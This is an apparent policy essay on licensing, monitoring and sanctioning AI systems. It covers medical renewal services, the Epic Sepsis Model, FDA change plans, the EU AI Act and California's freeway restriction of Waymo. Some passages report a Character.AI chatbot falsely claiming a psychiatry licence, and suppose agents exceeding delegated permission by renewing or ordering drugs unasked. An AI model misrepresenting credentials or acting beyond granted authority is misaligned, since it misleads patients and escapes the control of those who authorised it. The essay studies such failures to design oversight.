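A physician who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may be answerable for them in name only. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. In her account, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

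A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description well. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

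An authority could judge whether a reviewer has real control by asking whether that person has enough time, enough information and the power to refuse. Suppose a company receives 100,000 renewal requests a year and employs one physician to approve them. Working eight hours a day for 230 days, the physician has about 66 seconds for each. To allow five minutes per request, the company would need four or five physicians. If a dangerous renewal gets through, the medical board could suspend the physician, but a replacement would face the same queue and would probably make the same mistakes. The company should answer for its decision to hire only one physician.

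Signatures are still useful despite this serious objection to relying on them. If the service cannot legally run without one, a physician can stop it by refusing to work through an unmanageable queue, and the risk of losing a licence is a good reason to refuse. AB 1979 helps by placing a duty on the clinic as well as the clinician. Holland & Knight also doubt that nominal or delayed review, or review that cannot change the recommendation, will protect a company legally.

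A limit on workload would be easier to enforce than a duty to preserve judgment. As introduced, Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 limited how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor at a time. A medical licence could similarly cap how many renewals each reviewer handles and require the company to log how long each review took. Utah avoids the crumple zone in another way, by agreeing not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, but this relies more on holding the company accountable.

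### Authorising a firm with named people

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm in England built around AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system drafts letters and court documents, but the client must approve each step. The regulator did not allow the system to propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms, and named solicitors answer for everything the system produces.

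A client who loses money because of a bad document can therefore claim against an insured firm, and the regulator can question and discipline particular people. The firm cannot escape its duties by blaming whoever supplied the model. The firm's co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, said at the launch that he was checking every output and planned to check only samples later. He is a better person to hold responsible than a hired reviewer because he can slow the service when the checks fall behind.

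This arrangement seems the most promising of the ones the professions use, but it may not work as well in a large company, where the named person could be a junior employee with no say over staffing or updates. The Cicero bill has a similar problem, since the physician overseeing the AI is not automatically liable for its decisions. A licence should require the company to name someone with the power to stop the service.

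### Moving liability to the developer

Bressman and colleagues propose moving liability from clinicians and hospitals to the developer as the AI becomes more autonomous. The UK Act's immunity for people in the driver's seat rests on the same idea. A clinician who never sees a case cannot prevent an error in it. The developer is usually the only party that can correct the system's behaviour, and it can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers.

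Autonomy is hard to measure. If a clinic halves its reviewing staff and the remaining physicians catch fewer errors, more unsafe renewals reach patients. Formally, the system has no more autonomy, because a physician still approves everything. The developer is responsible for the bad recommendations, but the clinic's staffing cut let more of them through.

A fairer rule would tie each party's share of liability to what it controls. The developer could declare an error rate when it applies for the licence and pay for harm from errors above that rate. The clinic would pay if it reviewed fewer cases than the licence required or reviewed them faster than the licence allowed. Courts would still have to divide the cost of errors that happened even though both had met these terms.

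A harmed patient should not have to wait while the clinic blames the vendor and the vendor blames the owner of the model. A rule like Britain's for car insurance, under which the insurer pays first, would help. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive instead treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was negligent. They must still show that a defect caused the harm, although courts may presume this when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

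### Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies

All these arrangements assume that somebody has applied for permission. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which had no such permission. The company's platform, Character.AI, lets people talk to AI characters, most of them created by other users. According to the complaint, as National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) summarises it, a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a character described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty and tired. It mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

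The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop practising medicine unlawfully. Mondaq's *Character Flaw* points out that the board relies on a general licensing statute, not a law about AI. The statute forbids "any person" to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a valid licence. According to the board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), it does not need to show that the conduct injured anybody. The board can therefore use the statute to act quickly, before a patient comes to harm.

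Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional, that people use them for entertainment and role play, and that the platform carries disclaimers. The court will have to decide whether a company practises medicine when a character on its platform claims to be a doctor. The invented licence number weakens the company's defence, since a user has little reason to read it as part of a story. But if the board wins mainly because the chatbot claimed a professional title, another company could avoid a similar ruling by having its chatbot give the same advice without the title.

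*AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) reports that the suit was still pending in mid-August, and Holland & Knight's account of 9 November reports no ruling. Even a complete victory for the board would meet the four requirements only in part. The board has identified a company and documented one investigator's conversation, and the court could enforce an injunction. But the board did not ask for compensation for users, and the company holds no licence that the board could restrict or revoke.

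Other states have used consumer law. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over alleged harm to children, partly under the state's consumer protection statute. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led people to think it could diagnose illness. By naming Altman, Florida is trying to hold a person responsible as well as a company. Medical licensing does this routinely, but it is unusual for software.

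### Identifiers for software agents

The San Bruno police could see which car had broken the law, and the Pennsylvania investigator knew which platform he was using. An AI agent that acts across many websites may be much harder to trace. Suppose a patient's personal agent requests a renewal, and a pharmacy later finds that the same agent, or a copy of it, has ordered tablets for fifty invented patients. The pharmacy would have a log of the orders but might not know who sent the agent.

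Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a remedy that participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. It would work as follows:

1. The agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, registers it with an independent registry.
2. The registry issues an identifier that, like a number plate, does not reveal the principal's name to everyone who sees it.
3. A pharmacy dealing with the agent can check that the identifier exists. For riskier transactions, it can ask for parts of the agent's "profile", such as the models it uses, what it may do and who authorised that.
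4. If the agent causes harm, the victim or an investigator asks the registry to trace it to the principal. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and disclose them only through a legal process.

Unlike a car, an agent can be copied a thousand times, split into different versions or merged with another agent. The registry would therefore have to record each agent's ancestry and permissions, even for agents that exist for only a fraction of a second.

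This is still a proposal. Hadfield and colleagues write that developers are in the early stages of work on many relevant protocols and standards. They believe the scheme could start through industry adoption, without new legislation. Websites could choose whether to check for an identifier, so a malicious agent could deal with those that do not. A licensing authority could close part of this gap by requiring pharmacies to refuse prescription requests from unregistered agents.

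An identifier also does not guarantee that the principal can pay. Argentina's congress is considering a bill that would give legal personality to companies run entirely by AI agents, and Delaware has a similar proposal. A victim could then sue the agent's own company, but that company might have almost no assets. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use such companies to evade liability, and doubt that accountability requires legal personality for AI. A state that allowed these companies could at least require insurance and a human or an established company to take responsibility for each one.

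### Certifying authority and records as well as ability

An agent may complete a task perfectly without permission to do it. For example, a patient could allow an agent to renew one blood-pressure drug, and the agent could renew all the patient's other prescriptions too. It would still get full marks on an examination that tested only whether the prescriptions were medically sound.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certifying agents for more than task success. It considers who should decide whether an agent may use a person's online account, such as a patient's account with a pharmacy. Its model has three parties (the user, the agent's provider and the platform) and compares three rules. If the platform can exclude any agent, it can wait until users and providers have invested in the service and then demand a large share of the benefit. Users and providers expect this, so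 they invest too little. If users have an unconditional right to send an agent, the provider spends too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm.

Their third rule protects an agent's access to a platform only if the agent meets a verifiable standard. The user must have explicitly authorised the agent and be able to withdraw that permission, and an auditor must be able to check what the agent did. The agent must also limit its use of data and the load it puts on the platform. To see why this could work, suppose a safeguard costs the provider $100,000 and prevents $150,000 of harm, of which the provider would have borne $60,000. Without a certification requirement, the provider would not buy the safeguard, since it would lose $40,000. If certification requires the safeguard and access to the platform is worth more than $40,000, the provider will buy it.

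The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is purely theoretical. Zhang and Xu ran simulations with values they chose to illustrate the model, not to estimate what would happen on a real platform. The result also depends on a certifier that can recognise a safe agent.

Testing whether an agent stays within its authority would not be especially difficult. An examiner could give the renewal agent permission to order one drug, give it an easy chance to order another, and then withdraw permission halfway through a request to see whether it stops. The examiner would then ask the company to show from its logs who had authorised each step. An agent that made no medical errors in 100 cases but exceeded its permission in five of them would fail.

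Some acts may be too important to delegate to an AI agent. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a "traffic light" system for the EU, with tiers of authorisation based on risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. A licence for the renewal service might let the agent renew a low-risk drug on its own, require a physician's approval for an anticoagulant, and forbid the agent to consent to treatment on a patient's behalf.

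## How does an approval stay valid after the system or its surroundings change?

Suppose a state licenses the renewal AI in January, after it has passed an examination and a period of supervised practice. By December, the supplier has replaced the underlying model twice, and the clinic has taken over a practice with much older patients. The clinic's physicians now skim the cases they are supposed to check, and receptionists use the system to answer questions about side effects. Nobody set out to deceive the authority, but the evidence it used to grant the license no longer matches the service.

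### Four sources of drift

A developer may update the system by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, adjusting the score at which it refuses a request or connecting it to another database. An update that improves the average result can still make results worse for some kinds of cases. Doctors' knowledge also goes out of date, but far more slowly.

Sometimes the supplier decides to update a model, rather than the licence holder. Many companies rent a model over the internet, so the supplier can replace it to save money or to fix a fault unrelated to prescriptions. If the supplier also retires the old version, the renewal company has to accept the new one, find another supplier or stop offering the service.

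A system can become unsafe when its setting changes, even if nobody has modified it. Researchers may discover a new danger in a common drug. Users may also start to use the system differently, as when patients learn which answers get them their tablets quickly. A clinic may also use the system for a group of patients or a task that the authority never considered.

| Source of drift | Example | Check most likely to reveal it |
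|---|---|---|
| Updated system | The supplier replaces the model | Retesting the new version |
| Changed setting | The pharmacy moves its allergy codes | Monitoring incoming records and recent errors |
| Changed reliance | Physicians approve cases without reading them | Planted errors and review times |
| New use | The clinic adds patients over eighty | Comparing logs with the licence's scope of practice |

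### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, which Bergman cites in his argument for local testing, is a well-documented case of performance that did not carry over to a new setting. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can start treatment early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

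Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations.

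Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The new hospital therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Still, results also varied widely between outside evaluations, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. An authority would need to set the definition of success as well as test the model locally.

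Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals can train this version on their own past patients, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had trained the model this way. The table shows the results for each health system, with the alert threshold set so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

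| Health system | AUC | Score needed to trigger an alert | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But the alert thresholds varied so much between sites that a hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour, and at Michigan the researchers excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases because no blood count was available in time. They did not measure whether the model saves lives.

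The study also shows how users' responses to alerts can distort the evidence. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and all four systems had already used alerts from the old version.

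### A certificate for one exact version

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A licence for the model would therefore be of little use unless it named the version.

A licence can identify a version by its hash, a short code calculated from the system's files. Changing even one character in the files almost certainly changes the hash, so an inspector can check whether the running system matches the approved one. The hash should cover the instructions, thresholds and data connections as well as the model.

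*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test results and to limits on what it may do. The verdict is approved, conditional or rejected. The paper describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two names on a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accent marks. A certificate that recorded only the model's version would not have revealed such a change.

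The certificate also depends on the quality of the tests. In the pilot, scenarios generated from a formal description of each industry's rules covered more of the regulatory requirements than a common alternative did (48.3 per cent compared with 33.1 per cent), but still left more than half untested.

A company that rents its model cannot calculate the hash, because it does not have the files. Its contract could require the supplier to keep the approved version available for the length of the licence, record which version answered each request and give notice of any replacement. The company could also send the same 300 test cases every night and check whether any answers change. If a new model would answer 2 per cent of such cases differently, the chance that at least one of the 300 answers changes is 1 − 0.98^300, or about 99.8 per cent. Some models' answers vary even when the model stays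 the same, so the company would first have to measure the normal variation.

A replacement could also pass every test and still fail later. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can give identical results on all the data used for certification but behave differently once conditions change. Suppose pharmacy records have a field for transferred prescriptions, and it is blank in every test case. One model ignores the field, while another approves any request where it is filled in. No analysis of their test answers can distinguish them, but the second becomes dangerous when pharmacies start using the field.

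The proof shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common. An examiner who thought to fill in the field would find the fault, but nobody can try every combination of inputs. For models that customers cannot inspect, Shakhovska and colleagues recommend audits at the supplier or leaving a copy of the model with a trusted third party. A small clinic could not demand this of a large supplier, but a licensing authority might.

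### Expiry and retesting

An expiry date, such as the one in Bergman and colleagues' plan, requires the holder to show again that the system qualifies, even if nobody has noticed a change. If a harmful change is equally likely at any point in a two-year term and only the renewal test would reveal it, it will go unnoticed for a year on average. A shorter term reduces this delay but raises the cost of testing.

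When an approval expires, the retest must use recent cases from the places that use the system. Repeating the original test would show if the model had got worse, but an unchanged model would get the same score even if the patients had changed. Because retests happen only at expiry, they are best suited to detecting slow changes, and faster changes need continuous monitoring.

### Monitoring with a control chart

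The authority can set a limit on errors in advance and require the company to act when errors exceed it. Using a control chart, which factories have long used to watch for defects, the authority can set the limit high enough that chance alone will rarely cause an alarm.

Suppose the authority approved the renewal AI with an error rate of 2 per cent and reviewers check *n* cases a month. If the true rate stays at *p* = 0.02, the expected number of errors is *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations above the expected number:

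limit = *np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*))

With 1,000 checked cases, the expected number of errors is 20 and the standard deviation is about 4.4. The limit is 33.3, so the alarm goes off at 34 errors. The table compares this with the result for a clinic that checks 100 cases.

| Cases checked each month | Expected errors | Alarm at | Chance of catching a rise to 4% in the first month | Average time to an alarm |
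|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 34 | About 85% | Just over 1 month |
| 100 | 2 | 7 | About 11% | About 9 months |

The larger sample would give a false alarm in only about one month in 400. But if the error rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the rise in the first month. A cumulative chart, which adds up the excess errors from month to month, usually detects small but lasting rises sooner.

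Ten clinics that each check 100 cases could pool their results, which would help detect a bad update that affected them all but would not help much with a local problem. If the error rate doubled at one clinic and stayed the same at the other nine, the expected total number of errors would rise only from 20 to 22, and the chance of an alarm that month would be about 1 per cent. An authority should therefore require a pooled chart for the system and a separate cumulative chart for each clinic.

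Checking enough cases is difficult. A service in Utah that sampled 10 per cent of its renewals, the top of Doctronic's long-term range, would need 10,000 renewals a month to get 1,000 checked cases. The authority would also still have to plant errors, as in a pilot, because inattentive reviewers could hide a rise in the true error rate by missing errors. Dangerous errors need a separate limit, as they need a separate pass mark in an examination.

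The company can detect some changes before anyone has checked an answer by tracking the share of patients over eighty, the number of blank allergy fields or the mix of drugs. It can also send unfamiliar cases to a physician. Shakhovska and colleagues report that a monitor using only unlabelled inputs reduced errors by 28 per cent when it let the system decline cases. That result comes from their own experiments and may not carry over to prescriptions.

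Someone also has to understand the alarms and respond. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, propose training some physicians to detect drift and manage updates, either as a new specialty or within an existing one. A rural clinic is unlikely to have its own specialist and might have to share one with other clinics. The licence should specify what happens after an alarm, such as having physicians review every renewal again until the company has found the cause.

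### The FDA's change control plans

A regulator can also approve some changes before the developer makes them. In 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to do this for medical devices through a "predetermined change control plan", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA detailed the process in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that uses a plan has to follow it.

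The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The process would go as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications. It specifies how much the false alarms should fall and how much sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, may change. It also states how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.
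2. The manufacturer writes a modification protocol. This covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance.
3. The manufacturer assesses the impact. It compares each modification with the original device, considers risks such as bias against some patients, and examines how the modifications affect one another and what they do in combination.
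4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. It can ask for revisions, or authorise the device without the plan if problems remain.
5. The manufacturer carries out the modification and tests it. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results, updates the labelling, informs users and releases it without another application. If it fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must not release that modification.

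If the retrained software could also predict instability before it began, the manufacturer would need a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan did not include it. A manufacturer must also apply again if it departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned improvement but evaluates it against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Selling a device that deviates from its plan can lead to seizure of the device or an injunction.

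The plans mainly cover updates. The device has to keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a tool for clinicians into one for patients. The plans can also cover some differences between settings, since the FDA allows them to include local versions for particular hospitals. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring plans to detect changes in the data after a device is in use.

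A plan is harder to write for a rented model. The renewal company could specify the tests that a replacement must pass, but it could not describe how the supplier will train a model that does not yet exist. Either the supplier would have to share that information, or the FDA would have to rely more on the tests.

Companies have used the plans to update their systems. For example, the developer of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, retrained it under an authorised plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

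But most manufacturers do not have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (17 per cent) included one. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025 (10 per cent). The two counts may not be fully comparable, but they give no sign of growing use. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a "missed opportunity", as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

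Low use does not show that the plans fail, because some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices much, and many small changes need no application anyway. An FDA official said in 2025 that companies still sometimes propose plans for these small changes, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Still, the low use suggests that most AI devices will not have a plan if plans remain optional.

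### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, takes a similar approach. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

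The EU's approach differs from the FDA's mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale, whereas the EU lets providers do their own assessments of most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit. A provider could therefore describe its planned changes too broadly without an outsider noticing until later. Certificates from outside bodies, where the Act requires them, last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

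The Act deals more directly with changes by other companies. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Providers and their suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That should help a provider whose supplier wants to replace the model it supplies, although it does not let the provider veto the change.

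Providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for the most serious ones. Organisations using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. The Act does not set a numerical alarm limit, so two providers could both comply while using very different charts.

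These duties do not apply yet because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This spares existing users a sudden disruption but gives developers a reason to put off major improvements to old systems.

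### Retesting every update or exempting small ones

Retesting every update can delay repairs. Suppose a fault in the renewal AI causes 20 dangerous renewals a month and the developer has a repair ready. If the authority takes three months to retest the system, about 60 more patients will receive dangerous prescriptions.

Exempting small updates lets their effects accumulate. Suppose the authority exempts any update that raises the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. Ten such updates could double the rate from 2 to 4 per cent without breaking the rule. The FDA's answer is to compare each new version with the original as well as the last one. This is the right principle, but reliably distinguishing an error rate of 2.2 per cent from 2 per cent takes tens of thousands of cases. A developer could run that many simulated cases but could hardly ask physicians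 to review that many real ones.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. The faulty rule at the Vietnamese bank was only a setting, but it let names on a sanctions list through. An authority would do better to sort updates by what they allow the system to do:

- An update that only makes the system more cautious, such as removing a drug from its list, could take effect at once, with notice to the authority. Patients would lose some convenience, so physicians would have to handle the extra cases promptly.
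- An update within an approved plan could take effect after passing an automated examination with new questions.
- An update that adds drugs, patients or autonomy would need fresh approval, as would a new underlying model that no plan covers. Until then, physicians could review every renewal.

A developer making an urgent repair could block the affected renewals immediately and take more time to change the model. Repairs can fail, as one of Waymo's did, so the company should keep the previous version ready where its supplier allows it. It could also release the new version to a few clinics first. If errors then rose only at those clinics, the update would be the likely cause, whereas a rise at every clinic would give the company reason to look for a change in the patients or their records.

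## When should a licence be restricted, suspended or revoked?

If a repair fails, or the company hid the fault, the authority has to decide whether to restrict, suspend or revoke the licence. It has to weigh the danger to people against the harm of depriving them of a service that may be safe in most respects.

### The ladder of sanctions

| Sanction | Effect on the renewal company | Failure it suits |
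|---|---|---|
| Warning | Keeps its full licence but must repair a recorded fault by a set date | An isolated fault that the company reported itself |
| Probation | Keeps its full licence but must send logs every week and have physicians check more cases | Mild drift whose cause the company is still looking for |
| Restriction | Loses some drugs, patients, places or autonomy | Incompetence with known limits, or use beyond the approved scope |
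| Suspension | Stops until it meets stated conditions | Deception, incompetence with unknown limits, or nobody to answer for harm |
| Revocation | Stops for good unless it applies again | Repeated deception, or a dangerous fault it cannot repair |

The authority can impose a severe sanction without trying milder ones first. The right sanction depends on how dangerous the fault is and whether the authority knows which cases it affects. If tests show that the renewal AI is reliable with every drug except anticoagulants, the authority can protect the patients at risk by removing anticoagulants from the AI's scope of practice, while other patients keep the service.

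Such a restriction relies on good evidence about the other drugs. If the company left failed cases out of its test results, the authority no longer knows which drugs are safe, because all its information about them came from that company. It should then suspend the whole licence until someone else has repeated the tests, much as California suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had withheld safety information. A smaller sanction might be enough if independent records, such as those from pharmacies, confirm that the rest of the service is sound.

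A company also needs to stop if it has nobody to answer for harm, for example because its insurer has withdrawn or its responsible official has resigned, but the authority can lift the suspension as soon as the company finds a replacement. If a system has drifted, the company can often go back to the last approved version or have physicians review every case, so suspension is necessary only if neither is possible.

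### California's restriction of Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 of cars driving past signs closing freeway ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. That month, a car drove through a construction zone with police chasing it, and its passenger recalled that it sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

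Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 driving systems. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, though *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) dates the return to late July.

The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

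On 11 November, the California DMV restricted Waymo's driverless deployment and testing permits, barring its cars from all the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and noted that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said it had also paused freeway trips in its other markets, which Kelety lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to drive on surface streets, where it says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

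On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), they appear to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the order. As of 30 November, it had no final repair and was keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that update on 6 November.

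### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It called the new recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company also claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that injure someone.

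If those figures are roughly right, suspending the whole service would move many riders into more dangerous cars. The figures therefore support the DMV's choice of a restriction over revocation, which the California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have demanded (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, 2026). They are a weaker argument for letting the cars back onto freeways, because a service can be safe on average and still have a rare hazard. The absence of injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents is not very reassuring either. Even if the incidents were independent, that record would be compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 24 per cent per incident.

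Some figures used against Waymo are weak too. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but the count does not adjust for how far each company's cars drove.

The fault may not be confined to freeways. The recall about hand signals concerns intersections, and a CNN analysis in June found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres, some of them at emergency road closures, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called these incidents largely isolated. If its software is generally poor at following temporary instructions, restricting where its cars may drive removes only part of the danger. Freeways still need the strictest restrictions, because a car entering a work zone at high speed gives workers little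 time to move.

### What Waymo must prove to return

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The department has not given a timeline, and its public statement does not include a pass mark.

A short period without incidents would prove little. Waymo counted 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about 0.275 a day. If the same number of cars returned to the freeways and incidents were independent, the chance of no incidents in *t* days at the old rate would be about e^(−0.275*t*), which falls to 5 per cent after 11 days. So 11 days without incidents would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, but it would take about 109 to show that it had fallen by nine-tenths. The periods needed would be longer in practice because incidents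 are not independent. Several cars can enter the same closure, as happened in May and on 5 November.

Waymo cannot collect this evidence in California without a person in the car. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist on board (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This testing would probably involve far fewer cars than the commercial service did.

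Testing the cars in staged closures would be faster. If they handled 300 randomly chosen layouts of cones, signs and lighting without an error, the rule of three would put their failure rate in such closures below about 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. The regulator could then allow a small number of cars back and expand the service in steps. This would add some delay, but the regulator is justified in requiring more proof after a second failed repair than after a first fault.

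### One fault in every copy

Copies of a system share their faults, so Waymo reported the construction-zone defect in every recalled system. An earlier defect affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. In one incident, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus but drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

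A single order can stop every copy of an AI system at once, and a repair can follow quickly. Waymo installed its June update across the recalled fleet in about two weeks, but a repair that doesn't work can spread just as fast. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school-bus update failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. After a company installs an update, an authority should therefore keep the sanction in place until tests show that the fault is gone.

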